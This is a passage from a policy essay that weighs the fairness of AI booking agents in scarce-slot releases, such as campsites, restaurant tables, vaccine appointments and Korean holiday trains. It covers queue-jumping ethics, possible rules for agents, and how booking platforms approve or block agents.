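Alerts can also send appointments to people a clinic did not intend to serve. In rural Buckland, Massachusetts, people from out of town took almost all of a clinic's appointments within minutes of a Twitter alert, and the clinic cancelled the whole day, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Meet the Vaccine Appointment Bots*. Health officials in parts of New Jersey added steps to block bots, which they said favored the tech-savvy. The Associated Press's *Meet the vaccine appointment bots, and their foe* (2021) reported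 that the pharmacy chains Walgreens and CVS also took measures against automated booking.

Blocking bots could slow down the best-equipped searchers, but it didn't help the Potters. Without alerts, online appointments go to whoever happens to be checking the page, and the Potters couldn't check it because they had only a landline. Blocking also took help away from some families who had used bots to find appointments for older relatives.

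Personal help can get appointments for people who can't book for themselves. Suppose 1,000 older people want 100 appointments, but 50 of them can't use the website. The other 950 each have a 10.5% chance. If skilled volunteers get appointments for all 50, everyone else's chance falls to 5.3%. Fifty agents would cause the same loss, but the volunteers' slots go to people who previously had no chance. A public alert doesn't help people who can't use the website unless they know someone who follows it.

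Studies of who got vaccinated are consistent with the view that online booking disadvantaged some people, but they don't prove it. *Disparities in Internet Access and COVID-19 Vaccination in New York City* found higher vaccination rates in zip codes where more households had internet access. The comparison did not account for other differences between neighborhoods, such as age, income or trust in vaccines. In South Korea, people could reserve leftover doses online, which resemble cancelled slots. *Public's Experience with an Online Reservation System for Residual COVID-19 Vaccines* found that use of the system differed by age and education.

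Neither study compared people who used alerts or skilled helpers with people who searched alone. As with driving tests, nobody knows how many early slots shifted from one group to another because of automation. The New York study recommended walk-in vaccination sites and help by telephone and in person, especially where few households were online.

### Reserved seats on Korean trains

Since 2020, South Korea's national railway, KORAIL, has protected older passengers from having to compete for holiday tickets in a timed release. Tickets for Chuseok, the autumn harvest holiday, go on sale at announced times, weeks before travel. To make up for ending station sales of these tickets during the pandemic, KORAIL set aside 10% of seats for people aged 65 or over and registered disabled people, who could book on an earlier day, online or by phone (original rules: Asia Business Daily, *Korail·SR to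 Sell Chuseok Holiday Train Tickets '100% Contactless'*).

KORAIL has since expanded the scheme. In 2022 it removed its 1,000-person limit on telephone booking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chuseok Railroad Tickets Available for Reservation from the 16th for Three Days*. For the Lunar New Year in 2024 it raised the quota to 20% of seats and extended the booking period from one day to two. About 42% of the scheme's users for that holiday booked by phone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korail "Changed Holiday Reservations for Transportation-Disadvantaged, 9 out of 10 Satisfied"*.

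For Chuseok 2024, passengers in the protected groups booked about 112,000 seats, up from 76,000 a year earlier. Telephone bookings rose from about 5,000 seats to 13,000 after KORAIL reserved seats for callers and increased its phone staff from 70 to 120. In a survey of people who used the scheme, 97.6% were able to book the tickets they wanted, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korail "Over 90% Satisfaction with Chuseok Ticket Reservations for Transportation Vulnerable Groups"*.

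That success rate probably overstates how well the scheme worked. KORAIL sent the survey to 5,000 of the 27,000 people who took part in the booking, and 1,062 replied. The survey would have missed people who never managed to register or get through by phone. Tickets were also fairly easy to get at the time. For three years, passengers had booked only about 60% of holiday seats in advance, according to 박 (2026), in *추석 승차권 예매율, 짧아진 연휴에도 지난해보다 21.3%p 늘어*.

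Chuseok 2026 was a harder test because a shorter holiday concentrated demand. Passengers booked 84% of all seats and nearly 93% of seats on the fast KTX trains. The protected groups, which now included pregnant women, could book on 3 and 4 September, before general sales began on the 7th. Each early day covered different lines, so they had only one day to book a given route. Financial News' *KORAIL to Begin Chuseok Holiday Ticket Reservations on the 3rd* (2026) also reports that KORAIL had combined its services with those of another operator, SR, and that passengers who were members only of SR now had to register again before they could buy.

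*코레일 '2026 추석 승차권 예매'…경전선·중앙선·강릉선* (기, 2026) reports that passengers in the general sale had three minutes to finish booking after connecting. Older passengers who missed the advance day had to meet that limit or hope for leftover seats. *"자식한테 또 부탁하기도 그렇고"…앱 앞에서 막힌 추석 기차표* (한, 2026) describes older people who got stuck at the app and were reluctant to ask their children for help again.

An advance day for older people limits the harm from agents because they compete mainly with one another, and few of them are likely to have an agent. Suppose that people aged 65 and over can book 30 of the campground's 100 sites a day early, and that those who miss out can try again in the general release.

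| Group | People | Sites without agents | Sites with agents | Sites with agents and 30 reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, with an agent | 70 | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| Under 50, by hand | 630 | 63 | 16 | 0 |
| 65 and over, with an agent | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 65 and over, by hand | 294 | 29 | 8 | 24 |

The reserve brings the older group back to 30 sites, but all 16 sites they regain come from younger people who book by hand. Younger agent users lose none. Many of the younger people booking by hand may have low incomes or jobs that keep them off their phones, and KORAIL's scheme has no advance booking day for them.

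Relatives may also benefit from the reserved seats. The 27,000 people who used the scheme in 2024 booked about four seats each. That could be a return journey for an older couple or one-way tickets for a family of four.

### When an agent helps someone who struggles online

Agents could make booking fairer by helping people who find websites hard to use. Someone who can't get through the campground's booking form has no chance of reserving a campsite by hand, so even an unreliable agent would improve her odds. She could also ask in her own words, or by voice if the agent accepts it, without learning a new layout for every website.

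Sharp and colleagues argue that agents could reduce inequality in some ways and increase it in others. Agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people, easing burdens that fall most heavily on those with lower incomes. But affluent people could use better agents to get more from health care and the legal system, and people without agents could struggle if public services are designed as if everyone has one. Sharp and colleagues also distinguish between having access to an agent and being able to use it. Restaurant booking in ChatGPT is free, so the remaining barriers for an American diner are mostly to using it, such as a lack of skill or trust.

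AI use among older and poorer people is growing. In Pew's surveys, the share of people aged 65 and over who used chatbots rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, although the wording of the question changed slightly. Adults under 30 were 4.6 times as likely as people 65 and over to use chatbots in 2024, and 2.9 times as likely in 2026. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found the fastest growth in AI use among lower-income Americans and the biggest gains among people with less education.

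Even so, the gap is unlikely to close soon. Gottfried and colleagues asked people who never used chatbots whether they would start within a year, and 67% thought it unlikely. Another 16% said they were somewhat likely to start, and 5% said they were very or extremely likely.

Some older people don't need their own agents, because relatives can book for them. Using an agent makes this much less work for the relative, so a father may feel less awkward about asking his daughter again. But this helps only people who have a relative who can do this, and some providers require the customer's own account or identity.

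People who come to rely on an agent may also suffer more when it fails. Sharp and colleagues expect dependence to be greatest among those with the fewest alternatives. If a booking site blocks agents, a practiced user can go back to booking by hand, but someone who got an agent because she couldn't use the site can no longer book there.

The evidence so far suggests that an agent can help someone who struggles online without taking a slot from anyone else, as long as there are enough slots. When slots are scarce, the early gains will probably go mostly to younger, richer and better-educated people, because they use AI more and seem readier to let it act for them. This prediction rests on data about chatbot use and people's stated willingness to let AI act, because nobody has published figures on who books scarce slots with agents. Sharp and colleagues call for such measurements, including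 agent use by income.

The paper also discusses "universal basic agency," the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, perhaps provided by the government. A public agent could help the person who can't manage a booking form, but it would not get her a campsite if other people trying to book had faster agents. It also would not help someone like Allan Potter unless he could reach it by landline.

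## Is it unfair queue-jumping to use a fast agent against manual users?

A manual booker who loses a campsite to an agent may feel that the agent's user has jumped the queue. Queue-jumping means taking a place ahead of someone with an earlier claim to it. *Queue‐jumping arguments* (2024) points out that such accusations are usually analogies, and that people on both the left and the right make them, for example against private health care, refugee resettlement and extra help for people with learning disabilities. Whether the analogy fits here depends on whether there was a queue and whether the agent's user overtook anyone in it.

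### Is there a queue to jump?

A waiting list is a queue. Suppose a clinic has 30 people on its list and offers each cancelled appointment to the person at the top. One day a fault also shows a cancelled appointment on the public booking page for a minute, and an agent books it. The agent's user has gone ahead of 30 people with earlier claims. She has jumped the queue even if she didn't know about the list, though in that case the clinic is more to blame than she is.

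A timed release is a race rather than a queue, because nobody has a claim to a place before it opens. If campsite bookings open at 10 a.m., someone who has had the page open since 9:30 is no further ahead than someone who arrives on the hour. *The curse of the first* analyzes services that open at a set time and don't let people line up beforehand, such as the website where 4.5 million Danes look up their yearly tax assessments. Order of arrival counts only from the opening, so an agent that arrives a fifth of a second after 10:00 may be first without having overtaken anybody.

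In *First Come, First Served?* (2020), the philosophers John and Millum argue that waiting doesn't by itself give people a claim to be served next. They imagine that the American government is about to distribute a scarce supply of the flu drug Tamiflu and has given a commission until the end of the week to decide who should get it. On Monday, frightened people start lining up. John and Millum doubt that this obliges the government to serve them first, or even to count their waiting time. In their view, people gain a claim to be next only once a reasonably fair system that uses waiting time is in place.

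What counts as queue-jumping also depends on custom. In most of Britain, people expect to board a bus in the order they reached the stop, but in many parts of the United States, insisting on this would baffle people. There is no settled custom yet for AI booking agents, so people could still come to see using one as queue-jumping.

Some bookings combine a race and a queue. A ticket site may put visitors in a virtual waiting room and give each a place in the queue when the sale opens. After that, software that skips straight to the checkout is jumping the queue, but an agent that waits its turn is not. Most British driving test centers kept no waiting list, so a learner who used a cancellation finder to get a slot beat other people who wanted it but did not overtake anyone with a claim to it.

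Using an agent in a timed release is therefore not strictly queue-jumping. It could still be unfair, since a timed release is a race and people can cheat in races too.

### How people react when someone pushes in

In an experiment published in 1986, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues tested how people defend a real queue. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters*, assistants cut into 129 queues in New York, at betting shops, railway stations and elsewhere. Each intruder stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and faced forward. The intruder left after a minute, or sooner if someone objected.

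Somebody reacted in only about half of the queues, even counting dirty looks. People physically removed the intruder 10% of the time. When two intruders pushed in together, people objected 91% of the time. In other trials, the researchers' own assistants stood just behind the intruder and didn't protest. With two of these assistants between the intruder and the next person in the queue, objections fell to 5%.

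People who stayed silent may still have thought the intrusion was unfair. Milgram suggested that someone who challenges an intruder risks losing their own place, and that a fight would delay everyone. People in a queue also find it hard to organize because they all face the same way.

People who use agents have even less to fear from other people's disapproval. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) notes that scholars usually explain unwritten rules by the ability of close-knit groups to punish offenders. Strangers in a line are not close-knit, but they can see who pushed in. Someone booking manually online sees only that the place they wanted is gone, and the first few agents barely change anyone's chances. A lack of complaints about agents would therefore be weak evidence that people consider them fair.

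Later research suggests that people care about the rules as well as the delay. A team that included France Leclerc ran 120 trials at Grand Central Station in New York. When a stranger pushed in, the person behind objected in 37% of trials if nobody else was waiting and 60% if two more people were. When the newcomer appeared to be joining a friend, the rates were 10% and 13%. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that people also generally didn't mind an interruption caused by the service itself, such as a bank teller closing for a break. *Queuing Among U2 Fans* (Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco, 2008) found that fans who had waited overnight for places near the stage were upset even by intrusions behind them, which didn't affect their own places in line.

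If people react to agents in the same way, they may more readily accept an agent the restaurant has invited than one somebody runs privately, even when both take the same table.

### The case that it is unfair

A common argument for equal chances comes from the philosopher John Broome's 1990 article "Fairness." Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome uses "claim" to mean a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them, as a doctor's attention is owed to a patient. Fairness requires treating equal claims equally. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a lottery is fairer than simply picking a winner because it gives each the same chance. It still isn't perfectly fair, because one of them gets nothing. Saunders similarly treats an equal chance in *The Equality of Lotteries* as a substitute for the good to which each person has an equal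 claim.

At the campground with 100 sites and 1,000 campers, if only one camper uses an agent, that camper has a 100% chance of getting a site and everyone else has a 9.9% chance. Their chances differ this much even if they all have the same claim to a site.

Repetition makes this worse because the advantage of having an agent persists, whereas luck evens out over time. John and Millum give the example of choosing people in alphabetical order, which might be fair once but would favor the same people if repeated. With 5% adoption and a release every month, an agent's user would get 12 sites a year, while a manual booker would get about two every three years.

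The strength of this argument depends on what the provider owes people. A public campground arguably owes every citizen the same consideration, but a private steakhouse does not owe a stranger a table and may keep some for its regulars. John and Millum also accept that a good's owners have some freedom to decide who gets it.

Local residents may also have a stronger claim to some of the places, because they put up with the crowding and environmental damage that visitors cause. First-come, first-served booking already gives them no priority, and agents would bring in more outside competitors. Keiwan Wind, the McMaster professor Isaacs interviewed, worries that agents will search everywhere for cheap campgrounds and recreation programs on behalf of wealthier people who live far away.

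Broome's principle applies most directly to the campground, which chose to hand out sites by a race. The camper is not distributing anything, so to show that she does something wrong, we need a duty that applies to her.

John and Millum use the work of the political philosopher John Rawls to explain why queue-jumping is unfair. On his view, people who benefit from others' restraint in a cooperative scheme should accept the same restraint. At a ticket machine, for example, everyone agrees to stand in line instead of crowding around it. Someone who slips in at the front benefits from their restraint, because there is no crowd to push through, and makes everyone behind wait longer.

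Manual bookers in a timed release are all clicking as fast as they can, so they aren't holding back in this way. An agent's user exploits their restraint only if some of them could have used an agent but chose not to because they thought it was against the rules. This can easily happen on a platform that bans automation, but is less likely on one that welcomes it.

Another complaint is that the agent's user hasn't earned the site, while the other campers set alarms, rearranged their mornings and kept reloading the page. John and Millum doubt that this effort earns them much. Waiting time often reflects how much free time a person has, and getting up a little earlier is a weak reason to deserve a site. The effort can also use up most of a site's value, as calculated earlier, so avoiding that effort is a benefit.

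But effort does limit how many things each person tries for. John and Millum cite the legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, who argue that people who try harder may be those who expect to benefit more. Asking an agent takes one sentence, so someone with a passing interest in a restaurant can now beat a couple who have been trying for months to book their anniversary dinner. A lottery that is free to enter wouldn't favor the couple either, but it would give them the same chance as everyone else.

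Finally, an agent doesn't create more campsites, so whatever its user gains, somebody else loses. That alone can't make using one wrong, because it is equally true of booking by hand. But it does rule out a common defense of new technology, that other people end up better off too, as they do when a better plow lets a farmer grow more food.

There is a similar dispute over British private schools, which Jago and Kidd argue in *Private Schools and Queue-Jumping* let families jump the queue for university. They reject John White's defenses, which depend on whether anyone is harmed and on university places going to the best applicants. If families pay for an advantage in a contest for a fixed number of places, the child who just misses out has lost something, even though nobody can identify which family took the place. The same is true of the manual user who would have booked the last campsite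 if nobody had used an agent.

### The case that it is fair

If a site has no rule about agents, someone who uses one can reply that she hasn't broken any rules. This is a fair point if the provider knows that people use agents and has decided to leave the rules alone. It is much weaker if the provider wrote the rules before agents existed, just as runners in a village footrace would object to a bicycle even if the organizers had never thought to ban one.

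During partial adoption, anyone may use an agent only in the sense that nobody forbids it. Older, poorer and less educated people are much less likely to use even a chatbot. John and Millum consider first-come-first-served justifiable when people have roughly equal claims and are equally well placed to compete. A retired man with a landline is less well placed than a programmer whose agent runs all night.

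The defense also depends on most people not taking up the offer. If everyone had an equally fast agent, everyone would be back to a 10% chance and she would gain nothing.

Some manual bookers could use a free agent but prefer not to. Their complaint is weaker than that of people who can't use one, but it still has merit. An agent may need access to a person's email, passwords and payment card, which is a lot to ask for a fair chance at a public campsite. Wind describes how the advantage agents give some people pressures others to adopt them, until having one is almost required to take part.

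A stronger defense is that booking by hand was never fair. Wind says it already favored people with flexible schedules, digital skills and fast internet. John and Millum discuss similar criticisms from medical ethicists, who argue that first-come-first-served favors wealthier, better-educated and better-connected patients. They accept that it sometimes does, but think providers can often reduce the problem, for example by letting people with impaired mobility go to the front of a physical line.

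But existing unfairness in booking doesn't justify making it worse. The fairness of using an agent depends on whether it makes up for a disadvantage or increases an advantage its user already had.

The most general defense is that people may act through others. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an authorized agent. They compare the agent to a browser, since a website shouldn't normally refuse customers because of the browser they choose.

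This is a good reason to let agents take part, but a weaker one to let them do things their users never could, such as checking a page every 18 seconds for three weeks. Pattison and colleagues themselves say that an agent should face the same limits as its user, and that sites may restrict agents to prevent concrete harms such as overloaded servers.

People also hired others to wait for them long before there were AI agents. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel describes lobbyists in Washington who paid people to hold places at congressional hearings, and New Yorkers who paid people to line up for free tickets to Shakespeare in Central Park. A paid line-stander does not overtake anyone. The people behind lose one place, just as they would if the client had come in person.

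Sandel still objects, partly because the practice favors people who can pay and partly because it degrades things that were meant to be open to all. A Prindle Institute essay on selling tickets to the highest bidder adds that the people who can pay most aren't necessarily the ones who would value the experience most. It also uses Sandel's example of a moving wedding toast that the best man turns out to have bought online.

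Sandel's objection about money barely applies to a free agent, but it does apply to a premium one that beats all the others. His concern about degrading a good fits a public campground better than a steakhouse, which has always sold its dinners to people who could afford them. An agent can also watch a hundred booking pages at almost no extra cost, whereas a line-stander charges by the hour and can stand in only one line at a time.

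### Four people with agents

A blind woman who wants a campsite has a good case for using an agent. She needs three minutes to complete the booking form with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, and all the sites are booked within one. The agent makes up for a disadvantage that the campground's own website created. It may give her more than an equal chance, because while few people have agents, her chance of getting a site could be close to 100% when other people's is 10%. But she can't easily ask for an agent that is only as fast as a sighted person. If the campground's operators dislike the result, they can fix the form or set aside some sites for people who book by telephone.

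A nurse who works nights is asleep when booking opens at 10 a.m. She could ask a friend to book for her, and few people would call that cheating. If her friends are busy, an agent can do the same job, and it would only need to work at a friend's pace. A very fast agent gives her more of an advantage than her working hours justify, though she started from a worse position than most of her competitors.

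An investor wants a table at a famous restaurant, and his agent checks for one 200 times an hour. He probably already had a better chance than most people, since he may know someone at the restaurant or hold a card that comes with priority, and the agent adds to that advantage. But the restaurant doesn't owe anyone a table, and the person who misses out loses only a special dinner. Using the agent is mildly unfair, and the traffic it sends to the booking site may be a more serious problem than who gets the table.

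The fourth person has her agent book five restaurants for the same Saturday evening and plans to choose on the day. She needs only one table, so she keeps four from people who want them. Suppose 100 people do this at a city's 20 most popular restaurants, which have 50 tables each. They hold 500 of the 1,000 tables but will use only 100. If they release half of the other 400 too late for anyone else to book, 200 tables, or one in five, stay empty.

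Her conduct is the hardest of the four to defend, but her agent's speed has little to do with it. She would be doing the same thing if she booked all five tables by telephone. If everybody used an agent to book one table, they would all have an equal chance, but if everybody held five, 200 people would hold all 1,000 tables.

Wind's questions for judging an agent fit these cases well. He asks who the agent acts for, how much one person is acquiring, and whether it is assisting someone or getting around rules meant to give people equal access. All four users are acting for themselves, but only the last is taking more than she can use.

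### When people need the slot

Losing a medical appointment can delay a diagnosis, which is more serious than the disappointment of losing a restaurant table. Some people also have a much stronger claim to a medical appointment than others, which is less true of tables. Piller lists need as one possible source of claims, and John and Millum note that first-come-first-served attracts criticism when a provider could easily identify the people in greatest need but doesn't.

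Suppose a clinic releases ten appointments, first come, first served, and 20 patients try to book one, five of them urgently ill. If nobody has an agent, each patient has an even chance, so on average 2.5 urgent patients get in. If three of the less urgent patients have agents, the other 17 compete for seven appointments, and the average falls to about 2.1. If the clinic instead asks a few questions and sees urgent patients first, all five get in. First-come booking therefore excludes an average of 2.5 urgent patients even without agents, and the agents exclude about 0.4 more.

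An urgent patient who uses an agent to get ahead in a clinic's timed release has a stronger justification than someone who jumps a vaccine queue, because the clinic has not ranked patients by need. Wilkinson and Pugh (2021) argue in *Covid vaccines* that even vaccine queue-jumping was not always wrong. They were more worried about politicians and public figures getting around the rules, because this could reduce people's confidence in the scheme and their willingness to cooperate.

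Patients judge their own urgency, and most people who feel ill think they should be seen soon. An agent can't compare its user's symptoms with those of strangers, but it could ask her how long she can safely wait. If she is in no hurry, it could look for a later appointment and leave the earliest ones for other people. The delay would do her little harm and might greatly help someone else.

### How should the agent itself behave?

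The company that makes an agent decides what the agent will and won't do for its user. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. Under it, Claude should meet the standards of a conscientious professional, including not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

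In booking, as in negotiation, an agent tries to get its user something that others also want. The constitution would let Claude compete for a campsite as long as it did so honestly. It would weigh against giving false names to get around a one-site-per-person limit, because that deceives the campground. It is less clear whether holding five restaurant tables counts as harming third parties, since the loss is spread over several strangers and each loses only a chance of dinner.

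OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, in October 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, and minimizing harm is another of its five values. A user who asks for five tables has made her intent clear, and the harm to each person who misses out is small. The two values conflict here, and only a more specific rule would settle which should prevail. For a single fast booking, both documents seem to leave the decision largely to the user.

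More specific rules could limit an agent to one booking per person for any given time and require it to ask its user which restaurant she prefers before it books. The one-per-person limit should also cover places in virtual waiting rooms. If 1,000 people enter a waiting room that puts them in random order for 100 campsites, each has a 10% chance of getting a site. Someone whose agent opens 20 sessions has about an 88% chance of getting at least one.

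An agent could also check for cancellations less often. In the earlier race for a cancelled table, checking six times an hour instead of 200 would cut the agent's chance of getting the table from 91% to about 15%. Its user would still have about seven times the chance of any one manual booker, and the site would receive 97% fewer requests from the agent. Traffic is a concern for sites, and some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that agents may generate 20 times as much traffic as human users.

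Disclosure would help platforms enforce such limits. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and the person they act for. For sites that allow anonymous use, they suggest that the agent show only that someone has authorized it. A platform could then distinguish 50 agents acting for 50 users from 50 agents acting for one reseller. It could also measure how many of its scarce slots go to agents.

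But an honest agent, like the AI caller that Bouchon Racine's owner turned away, may lose to one that pretends to be a person. Pattison and colleagues therefore want both sides to have obligations. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only as much as needed to prevent specific harms.

Agents should be better than people at cancelling promptly. People forget bookings or put off the phone call, but an agent that can read its user's calendar can notice that she will be in another city and ask whether to give up the table. If the table is cancelled three days ahead, the restaurant can offer it to someone on its waiting list, but if it is cancelled at 6 p.m. on the day, it may stay empty.

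Some of these rules are easier for a developer to adopt alone. Users lose little when an agent cancels promptly or refuses to hold five tables. But they get fewer tables when it checks less often, so a company that limited its agent to one check every ten minutes might lose customers to a rival that allowed 200 an hour. Developers would probably have to agree on a limit, or booking platforms would have to impose one on all of them.

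## Does it matter whether the booking platform has approved the agent?

A booking platform can set limits for agents much more easily if it has approved them. An approved integration gives a named AI service access to live availability, under rules specific to that integration. An unapproved agent operates the platform's website as if it were the user. Both may book the same table, but the unapproved agent puts its user's account at risk.

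### Two routes to the same table

Resy offers an approved way to book inside ChatGPT, where the diner picks one of the available times and confirms the booking with Resy in the chat. Anthropic's *Resy* page describes a similar connector for Claude that checks live availability and books tables.

Every request on this route passes through a connection that Resy controls, so Resy can decide which tables to show, how many requests ChatGPT may send each minute and how many bookings one diner may hold. It also knows which bookings came from ChatGPT, and it can close the connection if there is a problem.

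An unapproved agent instead fills in the form on Resy's website using its user's account, or keeps checking the page for cancellations. Resy may not know that an agent is involved. It can only respond as it would to any suspicious visitor, by asking for proof that the visitor is human, refusing requests, cancelling bookings or closing the account.

Other agents bypass the platform by phoning businesses directly. Instinct's agent does this, according to *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026). Since 2 August, European Union rules have required such systems to say that they are not human. The restaurant can then refuse the booking, but the call still takes up the line. One person answering two-minute calls for an hour can take 30 of them, so if half come from agents, only 15 human callers get through.

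### What Resy, OpenTable and Yelp allow

Faisal reports that Resy banned bots outright after agents swarmed its restaurants. The ban must apply only to unapproved agents, since Resy offers booking through ChatGPT and Claude.

Resy's statements are mostly about resale. In a joint statement with the booking service Tock, Resy says that bots and unauthorized resellers cause no-shows and late cancellations, which hurt restaurants. It blocks bot traffic, cancels suspicious bookings and closes accounts in response. But according to a footnote on its security page, Resy also closes accounts that appear to use automated tools to get reservations. That would cover a diner who uses an agent only to book their own dinner, such as the investor who wanted a table at 4 Charles.

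The same page reports that Resy blocked more than 830 million instances of bot traffic in the first quarter of 2025, or about 9 million a day. It also reports that no-shows caused by bots and brokers fell by 90% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. That figure counts only no-shows by accounts that Resy closed, so it leaves out any bots that Resy missed. New York's ban on unauthorized resale also took effect during that year. Both figures date from before Muse and Dots, so they are weak evidence about personal agents.

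Resy's concern about no-shows is a better reason to ban resellers than personal agents. Resy's chief executive, explaining to Fox Business how the company spots bots, gave the example of someone making 100 reservations within two seconds. The investor wanted one table and would presumably have turned up for dinner, so the stronger objection to his agent is the traffic it caused.

Tock, which American Express owns along with Resy, has separate terms that let human concierges book for clients. Its *Terms of Use* (2025) forbid customers, and anyone they authorize, to use any automated system on the site. OpenTable's *Terms of Use* limit an ordinary diner to one booking per mealtime, but concierges and administrative assistants may be able to make several through special programs. A diner who employs an assistant therefore has an approved way to delegate, while someone with a free browser agent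 may not.

In July 2025, OpenTable's terms forbade people to use AI, specifically including assistants that work through a browser, to search or monitor the site without OpenTable's express authorization. The terms also made users responsible for whatever their agents do, and OpenTable suspends accounts after four no-shows within 12 months. A diner whose agent keeps booking the wrong evening could therefore be suspended even if OpenTable has approved the agent.

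The limit of one booking per mealtime would stop someone from holding five tables on OpenTable for the same Saturday evening. But OpenTable can't see what that person has booked on Resy. ChatGPT is connected to both, so OpenAI may be better placed than either platform to prevent duplicate bookings.

Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program, according to Neely's summary of a Verge report from 17 October. Neely suggests that any agent may be able to get in for the right fee. Yelp also has a reason to want agents, because booking inside ChatGPT brings it customers who didn't come through a Google search. Google supplies more than 70% of Yelp's American web traffic, PYMNTS reported.

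### The closures of 2026

Several large companies outside the restaurant business also restricted agents in 2026. The table's last column is an inference from how each company makes money.

| Company | Restriction | Likely commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents | Protects advertising and its own shopping agent |
| eBay | Forbids unauthorized agents to buy for users | Keeps buyers searching, and seeing advertisements, on eBay |
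| Delta and United | Block agents from booking flights | Keep direct contact with passengers and sell them extras |
| Williams-Sonoma | Bans customers' agents without written permission | Steers customers to its own assistant, Olive |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents from customer accounts | Keeps other companies from coming between it and its customers |

Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported Amazon's plans for the other two companies' agents. Websites usually turn away automated visitors with robots.txt, a file that names the programs that should stay out. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Muse did not give a name Amazon could list, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead.

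*Обмеження та заборони* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarizes some of the companies' reasons. In its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Amazon argues that Perplexity's shopping agent breaks Amazon's access rules and puts customers' data at risk. But Amazon doesn't object to automated shopping as such, since it runs a service called Buy for Me that buys from other brands' websites on a customer's behalf.

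JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned that some agents use customers' login details and read the screen to transfer money, which he called unsafe. This is a strong reason for a bank to block agents, because an unauthorized transfer could cost someone their savings. It is a weaker reason for a restaurant platform, where a mistake usually means an unwanted reservation and perhaps a cancellation fee.

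Williams-Sonoma, which sells cookware and furniture, changed its terms in October to refuse agents even if the customer has authorized them. The company did not respond to KQED's request for comment for *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026).

Some sites block agents by accident. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* that a site may mistake an agent for a program that copies its content. Walmart's checks interrupted Meta's Muse even though the two companies are partners, and InternetUA reports that the checks were not meant for AI assistants. Partnering with a site therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI company's agent can get through.

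### Does blocking an agent turn away a customer?

Meta argues that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Ginzburg (2026) adds in *If you block an AI agent* that the business may never find out it lost the customer. A frustrated person might complain, but an agent that can't book one flight offers its user three others. If the agent remembers the failure, it may avoid that airline next time.

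Ginzburg runs Encore AI, which builds agents, so he has an interest in more sites accepting them. Encore sent self-identifying agents to more than 1,500 organizations in 25 industries. It found that 26% of the sites blocked them and 94% had no direct way for an agent to connect. Only 1% let customers approve an agent for a limited task and withdraw that approval later.

The companies reply that a customer can't give permission on the companies' behalf. A customer may want an agent to act for them, but the company still runs the site and has to deal with fraud, excess traffic and disputed orders. Neely also says that a business that has spent 20 years building a direct relationship with customers doesn't want an AI company to come between them, keep the data and take part of the profit.

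Meta's argument is strongest when the business has something left to sell. An airline with 40 empty seats loses a fare if the agent books with a competitor. A restaurant that sells out within two minutes loses almost nothing by turning an agent away, because another diner will take the table. Agents have the greatest effect on manual bookers at these restaurants, so platforms lose little by blocking agents where it matters most for fairness.

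The platform as a whole may still lose. A diner whose agent can't use Resy for an ordinary Tuesday dinner might book on OpenTable instead. Resy could avoid this by letting agents book ordinary tables freely while setting stricter rules for the few restaurants that always sell out.

### Is an approved agent faster?

When a restaurant releases tables at a set time, booking through ChatGPT is probably slower than using the platform's own app. Resy promises ChatGPT users live availability, but it doesn't promise to show them tables earlier than other diners. Suppose a diner with the app open needs eight seconds to choose a table and confirm, while someone using ChatGPT might need 20 seconds to send the request, wait for an answer, choose a time and enter their details. If the tables are gone within 15 seconds, the ChatGPT user doesn't get one.

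Agents that use the approved route also lose most of their advantage in getting cancelled tables, because the diner has to choose a time and confirm it in the ChatGPT booking process that Resy describes.

A different approved channel could make agents much faster. In the earlier example based on 4 Charles, an agent that kept checking the page usually lost a cancelled table to someone with an alert. If the platform notified an approved agent immediately and let it book without asking for confirmation, the agent could finish in a second or two and win almost every time. This would also create far less traffic than repeated checking, so a platform could solve its traffic problem while making manual bookers' chances worse.

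How approval affects each group depends on how fast the approved agents are and whether the platform can block unapproved ones. Suppose 1,000 people want the campground's 100 sites: 60 people have approved agents, 40 have unapproved agents, and 900 book by hand. Anyone whose agent is blocked tries to book by hand instead.

| Situation | Approved agent user's chance | Unapproved agent user's chance | Manual booker's chance |
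|---|---|---|---|
| All agents are fast and none are blocked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Approved agents are fast, others are blocked | 100% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Approved agents are as slow as people, others are blocked | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Approved agents are as slow as people, others are fast and not blocked | 6.3% | 100% | 6.3% |

Blocking unapproved agents helps manual bookers in both cases, but it restores their original 10% chance only if approved agents have no speed advantage. In the last row, people who follow the rules do worst. A platform that slows its approved channel without blocking unapproved agents gives people a reason to switch to them.

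The risk of losing an account might stop them. Suppose a site is worth $100 to a camper and her account is worth $500 in future bookings. If the campground catches her using an unapproved agent, it cancels the booking and closes the account. Given the chances in the last row, the agent is worth using only if the campground catches fewer than about 16% of such users. Someone who only ever wants one booking has much less to lose.

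### Approval may favor large AI companies

A booking platform can negotiate with OpenAI or Anthropic, check their security and hold them responsible if something goes wrong. Someone running an open-source agent, whose code anyone can use and change, may have no company to negotiate on their behalf. Their agent might still have no approved access to the platform, even if it behaves just as well as ChatGPT.

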